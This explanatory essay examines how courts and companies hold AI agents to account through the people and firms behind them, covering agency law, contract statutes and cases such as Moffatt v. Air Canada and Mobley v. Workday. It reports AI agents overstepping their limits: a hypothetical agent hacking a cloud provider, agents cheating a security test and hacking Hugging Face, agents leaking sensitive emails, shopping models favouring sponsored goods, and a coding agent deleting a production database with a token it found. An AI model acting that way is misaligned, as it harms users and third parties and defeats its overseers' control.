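# How law and companies hold AI agents to account through the people behind them

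## What does it mean to hold an AI agent to account through a person?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers, writing and running code, booking restaurants and buying goods. When an agent causes a loss, nobody can sue it, fine it or send it to prison. Courts, regulators and companies instead act against the people and firms that built it, put it to work, pay for it or rent out the computers it runs on. Much of the law they use is old, mainly contract, negligence and the rules on acting through others. Private controls, such as account bans, access keys and card checks, are newer. Most of these methods assume that someone can find a person or firm behind the agent.

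### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other programs. No definition has won general agreement, but *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) uses the features that most definitions share: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. The paper comes from a working group of lawyers, officials and company representatives convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In a typical agent, a large language model does the planning and uses tools, usually ordinary code, to query a database or call another service.

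Older automation follows instructions that leave it nothing to decide, while an AI agent has to make choices. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, gives an example of each. Autopay can pay an electricity bill on the 15th of the month. Finding and buying the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old requires an agent, because someone has to choose the shop, the model and when to buy.

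The agent makes those choices, but the law cannot hold it responsible for them. A legal person is a human, or an entity such as a company, that can own property, owe duties and be sued. In most jurisdictions only a legal person can be liable, and AI agents do not qualify, as the Solicitors Journal explains in a review of the case law. The ordinary sanctions therefore don't work on an agent. Damages and fines are paid from a defendant's property, and an agent owns nothing in law, even if it holds the keys to a wallet full of money. An agent also has no body to imprison. An injunction works because the court can punish a party who disobeys it, so it fails against an agent too. A company can delete an agent, but that compensates nobody, and another copy can start from the same model within seconds.

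The Solicitors Journal found no court decision that directly addresses the question, and the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says only that American law "likely" will not treat agents as independent legal actors. Even so, the law is fairly clearly moving toward holding people and firms responsible. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on people and firms. Scholars such as Hadfield and Koh, cited in *Law at the Speed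 of AI* (2026), have also described a system in which agents would have their own legal personality and assets.

### Who is within reach

A principal is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product, and sometimes two companies divide that work. The operator, which statutes often call the "deployer", configures the agent and puts it to work. The user gives the agent its task. A private person who runs an assistant on her own laptop is both operator and user. Other firms supply what the agent needs or own the places where it acts, and they matter because they can often stop it without anyone's help.

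| Party | Part in the chain | What it can do, or what others can make it do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model or builds the agent product | Pay damages or fines; change or withdraw the product; disclose tests and logs |
| Operator | Configures the agent and puts it to work | Pay; switch the agent off; disclose its settings and instructions |
| User | Gives the agent its task | Pay for what the agent bought; withdraw a password or card |
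| Website | Runs the store or service where the agent acts | Block the agent; close an account; refund a purchase |
| Model provider | Runs the model and sells access to it, often as its developer | Cancel the access key; disclose who held it |
| Cloud host | Rents out the computers on which the agent runs | Shut down the server; disclose who rented it |
| Payment company | Issues the card or moves the money | Refuse, freeze or reverse a payment; disclose the account holder |

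It is hard to choose whom to hold to account because knowledge of an agent's use and control over its behaviour lie with different parties. Model developers, as the IMDA group observed, shape an agent's basic behaviour but know little about where it will be used. Deployers and users know the particular job but can do little to change the model's underlying tendencies. Bargaining power adds to the difficulty, because every firm in the chain can write a disclaimer into its terms. The group worried that the risk would pass down to the consumer, who is least able to judge it.

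Holding an agent to account through its principal requires that others can identify the principal, that a court or company can reach them, and that it can force them to pay or to stop. An anonymous account holder fails the first condition. A well-known firm in a country that ignores foreign judgments may fail the second, and a shell company with no money cannot pay. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that identification comes first, because the law cannot hold a human responsible until someone ties the agent's action to that human, much as know-your-customer rules tie a bank transfer to a person.

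Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is accountable for them. Their scheme, which Farrar (2026) describes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, borrows from medieval English animal law. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, ranks as a small pet dog because it makes mistakes that its owner has to correct. The "wolves" are dangerous systems with no identifiable owner, such as a future network of agents that earn money, write software and create further agents.

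Farrar offers a July 2026 incident as one version of the wolf. OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The example fits badly because, although OpenAI had lost control of its agents, their owner was still a known company with assets and an address.

### Courts and companies

Courts, regulators and prosecutors enforce the law. Companies enforce by banning users, refusing payments and revoking access. Revoking access means cancelling the account, key or permission that an agent uses to reach a model, host or service.

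Companies usually act faster than courts, mainly because they have less to prove. A store can close an account under its own terms of service without knowing who was at fault, or even who is behind the account. A claimant in court must name a defendant within the court's jurisdiction and show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. Litigation over agents can take years, according to the Solicitors Journal.

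A hypothetical case from the IMDA paper suggests how the time would be spent. Alice tells her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent can't open the document with her card details because the cloud company that stores it is doing maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask her before any high-impact step, but she is asleep and the class is filling up. So the agent hacks the cloud company's servers, which lengthens the outage and exposes other customers' files.

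To recover its losses in negligence, the cloud company would have to show that the model developer, the seller of the assistant or Alice herself owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable type of loss. The working group thought all three might have taken reasonable care. Some members believed that a claimant could almost never pinpoint what had gone wrong inside a model that learned its behaviour from data. Others answered that courts have dealt with difficult questions of proof before and that judges would adapt the common law case by case. In either case, the seller of the assistant could suspend Alice's agent the same night.

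A company can suspend an agent quickly, but that does not help the people whose files leaked. Only a court can order a defendant to compensate someone it has no contract with. A company also acts on its own judgement and in its own interest, and a user it bans by mistake may get no hearing.

### A shopping agent buys the wrong goods

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy one water filter for her refrigerator, for no more than $40. She has given the agent her password for an online store and her payment card details. A small software company sells the agent, which runs on a rented server and calls a large developer's model. The agent logs in, picks a filter for the wrong refrigerator, orders six and pays $190.

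The login already involves the store. Stores differ on whether they allow outside agents. CMS's *AI shopping agents* reports that Walmart lets US customers buy its goods inside ChatGPT and Gemini, while Amazon does not. A store that objects can block the agent, suspend the user's account or sue the software company. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at the customers' request. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the court's ground was that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The dispute then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

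Once the order goes through, the store will expect the user to pay. Under US agency law, whether she owes the money depends on how much authority she gave the agent, what the store could reasonably infer from her set-up, and what confirmations the checkout process required. Frankfurt Kurnit considers these questions unsettled. Her $40 limit probably helps her more against the software company, which received the instruction, than against the store, which never saw it.

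She could sue the software company for breach of contract or negligence, but its terms probably make users responsible for whatever their agents do. Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, expects UK courts to treat many such errors as poor performance of a service, for which the Consumer Rights Act 2015 offers repeat performance or a price reduction. She might also claim misrepresentation if the company had advertised the agent as neutral while its design favoured more expensive goods. The software company may in turn have a claim against the model developer under their contract, but the user is not a party to that contract and generally cannot rely on it.

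Few people would pursue any of this over $190; they would ask the store for a refund. One executive told Fortune (2026) that liability for unintended purchases is "wide open", and that companies are negotiating it among themselves without a common standard. Maher, in the same article, said that if his agent bought a Gap blazer he did not want, he would probably complain to Gap, whatever Gap's terms said. A store that wants to keep its customers may therefore absorb losses that no court would make it bear.

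If the store refuses, the user can dispute the charge with her card issuer. Under UK rules, a payment counts as authorised if the payer consented in the agreed form, usually with a PIN or a fingerprint, regardless of who chose the items. Coyle notes that credit card issuers commonly suspend or reverse a disputed charge while they investigate. With most debit cards or a bank transfer, the money has already left the user's account, and she has to try to get it back. The consumer group Which? says nobody yet knows whether the usual card protections cover a purchase made inside an AI platform.

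American specialists disagree about who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistaken purchase. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers owe for unauthorised electronic payments, such as debit-card purchases. The Consumer Bankers Association, which has an obvious interest in the answer, warns that the limit may not protect someone who gave an agent her card details, so she could have to pay for its mistakes. Card networks promise more than the Act requires, including zero liability for unauthorised transactions, but that doesn't settle whether the agent's mistaken purchase counts as unauthorised. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) fears instead that purchases by agents could greatly increase what banks owe under the Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E.

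Evidence will be a problem on either reading. A bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Better records would help establish the facts, but they would not determine who pays for something the user never approved, a gap Luitel (2026) points to in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*.

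The model provider and the cloud host would never hear about a mistaken order for six water filters. But if the same agent placed wrong orders for thousands of customers or began to use stolen cards, the provider could cancel the software company's access key, or the host could shut down the company's server. Either step could halt the agent for every customer at once.

### Two kinds of dependence

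These measures rely on people and firms in two different ways. A rule has legal dependence on a principal when it needs a legal person to bear the duty or the sanction. A clear example is *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Under this guidance, a business answers to the regulator for its AI agent as it does for an employee, even if another firm built the agent. Whether respondeat superior, an employer's liability for its employees' acts, extends to software is a separate question. The fine for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, so it needs a business to bear it.

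A control has practical dependence on a principal when it works because the agent needs someone's account, money or computers to act. The simplest example is an access key. Cancelling it stops an agent that has no other model to call, even if nobody knows who owns it. The dependence can also move from one supplier to another. A developer can cut off an agent that reaches its model over the internet, as the IMDA paper's annex notes, but not one that runs on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on other machines. That agent still depends on whoever supplies the machines, because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, an AI cannot run without computing power.

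An agent may lose one kind of dependence and keep the other. Software wallets may already let agents move money, negotiate terms and enter transactions without a human, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), although US law cannot hold the agents responsible when something goes wrong. If the shopping agent had paid from such a wallet, there might have been no card issuer to reverse the payment, but a lawsuit would still have needed a person or a company as the defendant. Assessing any control therefore means asking how much of it would remain if the responsible principal were gone.

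## Does the law that makes employers answer for employees apply to AI agents?

Under current American law, the rule that makes employers answer for their employees almost certainly does not apply to AI agents. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, his employer has to pay, even if he had a clean record when hired and was trained well. This rule, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), is a form of vicarious liability, which means being liable for someone else's wrong without being at fault yourself. The rule would help people harmed by AI agents, because they would not have to prove that anyone behind the agent had been careless. But an employer is liable only if its employee has committed a wrong, and a program cannot commit one in the legal sense. Scholars disagree about whether courts should extend the rule to software anyway.

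### What agency law covers

Respondeat superior belongs to the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as employees, brokers and lawyers. In the United States it is mostly state law made by judges. The usual reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary that courts often follow, though it does not bind them. Section 1.01 defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship", in which the agent must put the principal's interests first. It arises when the principal "manifests assent" to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees to do so. A program called an AI agent is a legal agent only if it meets this definition.

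A legal agent needs authority to commit the principal to a deal. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, based on the principal's own words or conduct. Suppose a restaurant owner introduces her buyer to a wine merchant after privately telling the buyer to spend no more than $500. A $900 order exceeds the buyer's actual authority, but the merchant can probably hold the owner to it. Contract law determines whether the same reasoning covers orders that software places.

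The Restatement has separate rules for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence or trespass for which a victim can claim damages.

| Rule | When the principal is liable | Must the principal be at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised acts (§7.04) | The principal authorised or later approved the agent's conduct, and it was a tort or would have been one if the principal had done it | No, but the principal must have authorised or approved the conduct |
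| Negligent selection or supervision (§7.05) | The principal was careless in choosing, training, supervising or keeping the agent, and this caused the harm | Yes |
| Respondeat superior (§7.07) | An employee committed a tort within the scope of employment | No |

Respondeat superior makes employers liable for their employees' torts, even if the employer was careful and never authorised the harmful act. It applies only to employees, meaning legal agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do the work. The tort must also fall within the scope of employment, which covers assigned work and anything else the employee does under the employer's control. It doesn't cover an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer in any way. For example, a driver who speeds to finish his deliveries is within the scope of employment, but one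 who uses the van to burgle a house is not.

### Why software does not fit

Both parties to an agency relationship must be persons, which section 1.04 of the Restatement defines as individuals or entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. The section's commentary on "electronic agents" concludes that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Powell writes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020) that the Restatement treats programs as "mere instrumentalities" of the person using them. The Restatement's drafters had in mind programs that enter into transactions within preset constraints. An AI agent chooses many more of its own steps, but it is still not a legal person, so it cannot be a principal or an agent either.

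A legal agent also has to consent. People can consent by doing the job, without announcing that they accept it. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, points out that under the Restatement's commentary, an agent's assent need not even reach the principal. These rules make consent easier to prove when the agent is someone who could have refused, but they don't give a program the capacity to agree, so doing the job does not by itself show that an AI agent consents.

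The third difficulty is that vicarious liability requires the agent to have committed a tort. An employer's liability under section 7.07 derives from the employee's, and negligence means breaching a duty of care, which software does not owe. In the IMDA group's hypothetical case, a user named Alice has an AI agent that hacks a cloud company to get her into a class. The agent has committed no tort for which she could be vicariously liable. Section 7.04 comes closer to making her liable, because it also covers conduct that would have been a tort if the principal had done it. But it requires the agent to have acted with authority, and Alice had told the agent to ask her before any high-impact step.

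A court would also struggle to apply the scope-of-employment test to AI agents. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the test depends on human failings such as drunkenness, fatigue and private motives. They cite a 1968 case, Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States, in which a drunk seaman returning to his ship opened the valves of a dry dock. The government had to pay for the damage because drunken sailors are a foreseeable risk of running ships, though a court might treat a truck driver's drinking differently.

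Their argument about motive is convincing. The hack was meant to get Alice into her class, so it served her purpose. But if software never has private purposes, almost everything an AI agent does will fall within the scope of its "employment", and the motive test will no longer limit liability. The foreseeability test suits AI agents better. A court could ask whether breaking through obstacles is a typical risk of giving an agent a goal and a deadline, much as the court in Bushey asked about sailors.

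### What difference it makes

If an AI agent is a tool, its user is responsible for how she uses it. A person who uses a program to cheat someone has committed fraud, just as if she had forged a letter. Cases are harder when the software does something its user neither wanted nor expected. According to the commentary on section 1.04, the user's legal position is then the same as when any other tool malfunctions.

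People harmed by an AI agent can be much worse off if the law treats it as equipment rather than as an employee. A delivery firm must pay for harm its driver carelessly causes, even if the firm itself did nothing wrong. But if the brakes on a well-maintained van fail without warning, the firm usually owes nothing, although the manufacturer might. Replacing staff with AI agents could therefore reduce what a firm owes to the people it harms.

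In tests that Cheong and colleagues describe, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone who was not their owner said the matter was urgent. A hospital would normally be vicariously liable if one of its clerks carelessly did the same. But if an AI agent did it, the patients might have to prove that the hospital had been careless in choosing, testing or restricting the software, unless a privacy statute gave them an easier claim. Section 7.05 makes principals liable for similar carelessness about human agents, so victims would mainly lose the claim against a hospital that took reasonable care.

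### Should courts extend the rule?

Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) proposes closing this gap by analogy. Courts would treat the AI as a legal agent and hold the person or firm behind it strictly liable, even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would not need to find out what went wrong inside a model. The firm that gained from using the agent would pay for its mistakes, as it does for those of its employees.

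Cheong and colleagues object that liability cannot deter software, which has nothing to lose. This is a good argument against threatening a program with punishment to keep it loyal, but a much weaker one against vicarious liability, which puts the financial pressure on the employer. People harmed by a delivery driver sue the delivery firm because the driver usually cannot pay, and the firm can then retrain him, restrict his work or dismiss him. An AI agent's operator can also restrict the agent or stop using it.

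A better objection is that nobody knows who the employer would be, because the developer, the host, the operator and the user each shape what the agent does. An outsider can also redirect the agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Courts have handled a simpler version of this problem when one firm lends a crane driver to another. They decide which firm must answer for him largely by asking who controlled his work. With an AI agent, though, each firm may control a part of its behaviour that the others cannot see or change.

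Cheong and colleagues would therefore rely more on legislation. They suggest separate duties for each firm in the chain, strict liability for defined kinds of harm, and presumptions against defendants who hold the evidence. They still accept the idea behind respondeat superior, that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk. They disagree with Lior mostly about whether courts can identify that party without a statute.

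Strict liability could also ruin small users. A florist who pays $20 a month for an AI assistant might owe millions for harm it causes in one night. Roman law offers a precedent for limiting such liability. The law treated slaves as property, and they could own nothing, but a master could entrust a slave with a fund, called the peculium, to trade with. People who dealt with the slave could sue the master, but generally only up to the value of the fund. If the master had ordered the transaction, he was liable in full.

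The owner of an AI agent could similarly entrust it with a fixed sum and be liable only for that amount. This might work for purchases, because a seller could check the fund before agreeing. It works badly for accidents. The cloud company never chose to deal with Alice's agent, and would bear nearly all the loss if her liability stopped at the $50 in the agent's wallet. Roman law did not rely on the peculium for wrongs either, and required a master whose slave injured someone to pay the damages or hand the slave over.

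### Judging the people instead

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin observe that many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. If an AI agent has no intentions, a firm could escape those rules by having software do what its employees may not. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people and companies behind the software to objective standards, such as reasonable care. A firm would not owe less care because it had used a program in place of a person. Desai and Riedl cite the paper in setting out the debate in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026).

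To apply an objective standard, courts need something to compare the conduct with. They judge a surgeon by what competent surgeons do, and they can draw on licensing rules, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases. Cheong and colleagues note that nothing similar exists for AI agents. Technical benchmarks rank models but don't establish what level of care is acceptable.

Ayres and Balkin's approach can withstand this objection because the court would be judging the firm. It could ask whether a reasonable hospital would have given the software access to every patient's file, or let it send records without a human check. Courts already decide similar questions. But a hospital that took every reasonable precaution would still owe nothing in negligence, so the main gap would remain. The choice between Ayres and Balkin's approach and Lior's depends largely on who should bear losses that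 nobody could reasonably have prevented.

Courts could also apply rules about intent by judging an AI agent's intent from its behavior. They would treat the agent as intending a result if it kept pursuing that result when circumstances changed, regardless of what was going on inside it. The firm could then answer for a deliberate deception even if no employee had planned it. Proving this would be hard. A model's written reasoning may omit what drove its answer, according to research that Cheong and colleagues review, and the same agent may behave differently on the next run. Courts would probably need detailed logs and repeated tests, and even then they would be attributing intent to a firm whose staff may not have wanted the result.

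### Agency law as a guide to design

Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software, and instead use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve. A human buyer may respect a spending limit because he fears losing his job, but a developer can build an AI agent's limit into an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. If a shop's payment API rejects any order above $40, the agent cannot place one through it. Desai and Riedl argue that such restrictions can be stronger than the legal discipline human agents face.

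However, an agent does not always go through an API built for it. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser as a person would. An ordinary web page may accept a $190 order without receiving any information about the spending limit the agent's user had set. A developer can still put its own checks between the agent and the browser, but someone has to require or pay for them.

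Computer science also has less to offer than law on loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have worked on making an agent do what its principal wants, but have neglected divided loyalties and the interests of outsiders. Cheong and colleagues report a study of 23 language models used for shopping recommendations, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A human broker who secretly did this for a commission would breach a duty to the client. Desai and Riedl propose including such duties of loyalty in the training that shapes a model's behaviour. That could prevent some losses, but it would not decide who pays for the rest.

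Kolt (2026) draws more widely on agency law in *Governing AI Agents*. He considers an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods the agent may use, when it should report back, or whether it may hire other agents. Agency law has long dealt with these problems of information, authority, loyalty and delegation, and Kolt finds it useful for identifying them.

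Kolt is more doubtful about the usual remedies. Principals normally pay agents to do well, watch what they do and punish them for breaches. These methods may fail when an AI agent's decisions are hard to interpret and too fast and numerous for anyone to check. Desai and Riedl would answer that software can be restricted in advance in ways that people cannot. A spending limit can work this way, but it is harder to write a restriction that rules out every dishonest way of making $1 million. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability and better ways to see what agents do.

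### Mobley v. Workday

One American lawsuit can look like a precedent for treating software as a legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

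Federal laws against discrimination at work define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), let Mobley's case go ahead on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's tools their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. It made no difference to the court that software did this work instead of a person. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that the tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they put protected groups at a disadvantage regardless of intent.

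The legal agent in this theory is Workday, a company that can sign contracts, own property and pay damages. Its software is evidence of what Workday did for the employers. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for its employee's tort, whereas Mobley wants to hold the agent liable for its own part in the discrimination. California's rules on employment discrimination, revised in October 2025, similarly define an agent as "any person acting on behalf of an employer", including a person who does so through an automated decision system.

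The judge, Rita Lin, tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. It therefore appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

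Workday might still argue that it is an independent contractor, because employers cannot see or direct how its scoring works. Chang replies that the Restatement requires only a right of control, even if the principal seldom uses it and leaves professional judgements to the agent. An employer can end the contract, switch off a feature or override a rejection. Chang's argument seems right for legal agency in general, which requires less control than employment. That control would not make Workday the employers' employee, but Mobley's claim does not require it to be one.

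Under Chang's theory, a vendor whose program merely applies the employer's own filter, as a spreadsheet might, would not be an agent. Chang also excludes a developer that publishes an open-weight model for employers to run themselves, because the developer has not agreed to act for them. Vendors whose products rank candidates for a human recruiter are harder to classify. Chang would treat these vendors as agents if recruiters almost always follow the ranking, which is sensible but will require evidence of how often recruiters follow it.

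No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which people can choose to join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss the claims under California law, because Workday is based there. The law firm Duane Morris describes that ruling as mainly procedural.

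More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that whether it acted as an agent depends on how each employer used the software for each job. If the judge agrees, applicants might have to prove agency separately for each rejection, which few could afford. She is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

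## When must the person or business using an agent answer for it?

A person or business that uses an AI agent usually has to honour the deals the agent makes, and a business is generally responsible for what its software tells customers. If the agent causes other harm, the victim normally has to prove that someone was careless. Recent statutes and official statements mostly rule out the excuse that the machine acted alone, without specifying how much care an operator must take.

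### Deals that software makes

In every US state except New York, the main law on automated deals is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. States adopted it so that nobody could escape a contract merely because it was electronic. It covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that people use to start or answer transactions without a human reviewing each step. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer, concludes that AI agents arguably fit this definition.

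Under section 14 of the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one. A buyer therefore cannot get out of an order by saying that no human agreed to it. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the "programming and use" of the machine. If a user's shopping agent clicks "I agree" at the checkout, she may also be bound by small print that nobody on her side has seen.

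Section 14 leaves the rest of contract law in place, including the rules on mistakes. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and receives 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. American courts generally excuse one side's mistake only if the other side had reason to know of it or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A shop that receives a household order for 202 boxes might well have reason to suspect an error. In another Proskauer example, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a £250 pair from Britain. The shop sees an ordinary sale, so the user will probably have to pay.

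Section 10 of UETA also covers errors, but its drafters were thinking of human mistakes. A person who makes an error while dealing with a seller's automated system can cancel if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. When her own agent misreads her request, the error is arguably the software's and not hers, so a court would have to stretch the wording to help her. Most online shops also show a summary before payment, which a court could treat as a chance to correct the order even if only the agent saw it.

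The federal E-SIGN Act is more cautious, accepting contracts made through electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It does not explain when an action is attributable. This could matter if a criminal hijacks an agent, or if a developer designs one to favour a partner's shop. Proskauer raises the second possibility because the developer's intention in programming the agent would then differ from the user's intention in using it. It doubts that a modest bias would free the user from the purchase. The user would more likely have to pay the shop and try to recover the money from the developer, whose terms usually disclaim responsibility.

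### What a chatbot tells a customer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot gave an answer saying that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,630 for flights there and back, applied within a week and spent months asking for a partial refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

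Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". This was his interpretation, as Air Canada never explained its argument. He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been weak for human staff too, since companies routinely answer for what their employees tell customers.

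Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. Rivers inferred that lack of care from very little evidence. Air Canada told Rivers nothing about how the chatbot worked, and could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. It also relied on contract terms without producing them. The case is famous but limited as a precedent, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and an airline with test results and a prominent warning might have done better.

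A German court, the regional court Munich I, went further on May 28, 2026, when it held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries shown with Google's search results. A summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under shifting names (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The judgment prohibits Google from repeating the false claims. Each violation can cost it up to €250,000 (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, 2026).

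A search engine that lists other people's pages generally only has to act once someone reports an unlawful one. The court denied Google that protection because the summaries were newly worded and made claims that appeared in no source. It also reasoned that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves, which resembled Air Canada's argument about its other web page (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The injunction is temporary, and Security Management (2026) reports that Google will appeal.

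German courts can prohibit a false statement without finding anyone at fault, although damages usually require fault. Google's position is also unusual because it both built the AI and published the answers. A shop that puts another company's model on its website could say it wrote neither the answer nor the software. The reasoning in Moffatt would still make the shop responsible, because Rivers asked whose website it was, not who had built the chatbot.

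### Nine seconds at PocketOS

When an agent causes damage, the claim against its operator is usually for negligence. An operator can be careless in choosing an agent, setting its access or monitoring it, much as an employer can be careless in supervising staff.

PocketOS, a small company that sells booking software to car rental firms, lost its database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a login didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

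To do that, the agent needed a token, which works as a password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file. Nobody at PocketOS had asked it to delete anything, but it then sent Railway a single request that took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored alongside it.

Crane says that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He points out that Railway already offered tokens with narrower access, but concedes that customers could not easily tell which one to choose. The narrower tokens he describes limit a program to one workspace or project, whereas PocketOS needed one that could only change domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that service's project might still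 have allowed the deletion.

Railway had also contributed by letting deletions through its API take effect at once, while customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway added the same delay to the API after the incident.

The rental firms were affected first, when people arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The recovery greatly reduced what anyone could claim, leaving a weekend of disruption, the cost of staff time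 and perhaps some lost rentals.

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. The main possible claims look like this:

| Who could sue whom | Main argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rental firms v. PocketOS | It failed to provide the booking service, and left a powerful token where its agent could find it | Their contracts may limit damages; PocketOS may have been as careful as similar firms |
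| PocketOS v. Anysphere | Cursor broke its safety rules, although Anysphere advertised protection against destructive commands | Anysphere's terms put much of the risk on users and cap damages |
| PocketOS v. Railway | Its API deleted live data at once, without asking for confirmation | Railway's terms may exclude damages for lost data |
| Rental firms v. Anysphere or Railway | Careless design foreseeably harmed PocketOS's customers | They have no contract, and American courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial loss |

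The rental firms have their best claim against PocketOS, because they paid it for a service. They may not have to prove carelessness to show a breach of contract. If they had to prove negligence, they could point to the stored token and the lack of a recent backup outside Railway. They could also criticise PocketOS for relying on written safety rules to restrain the agent. Crane himself later concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

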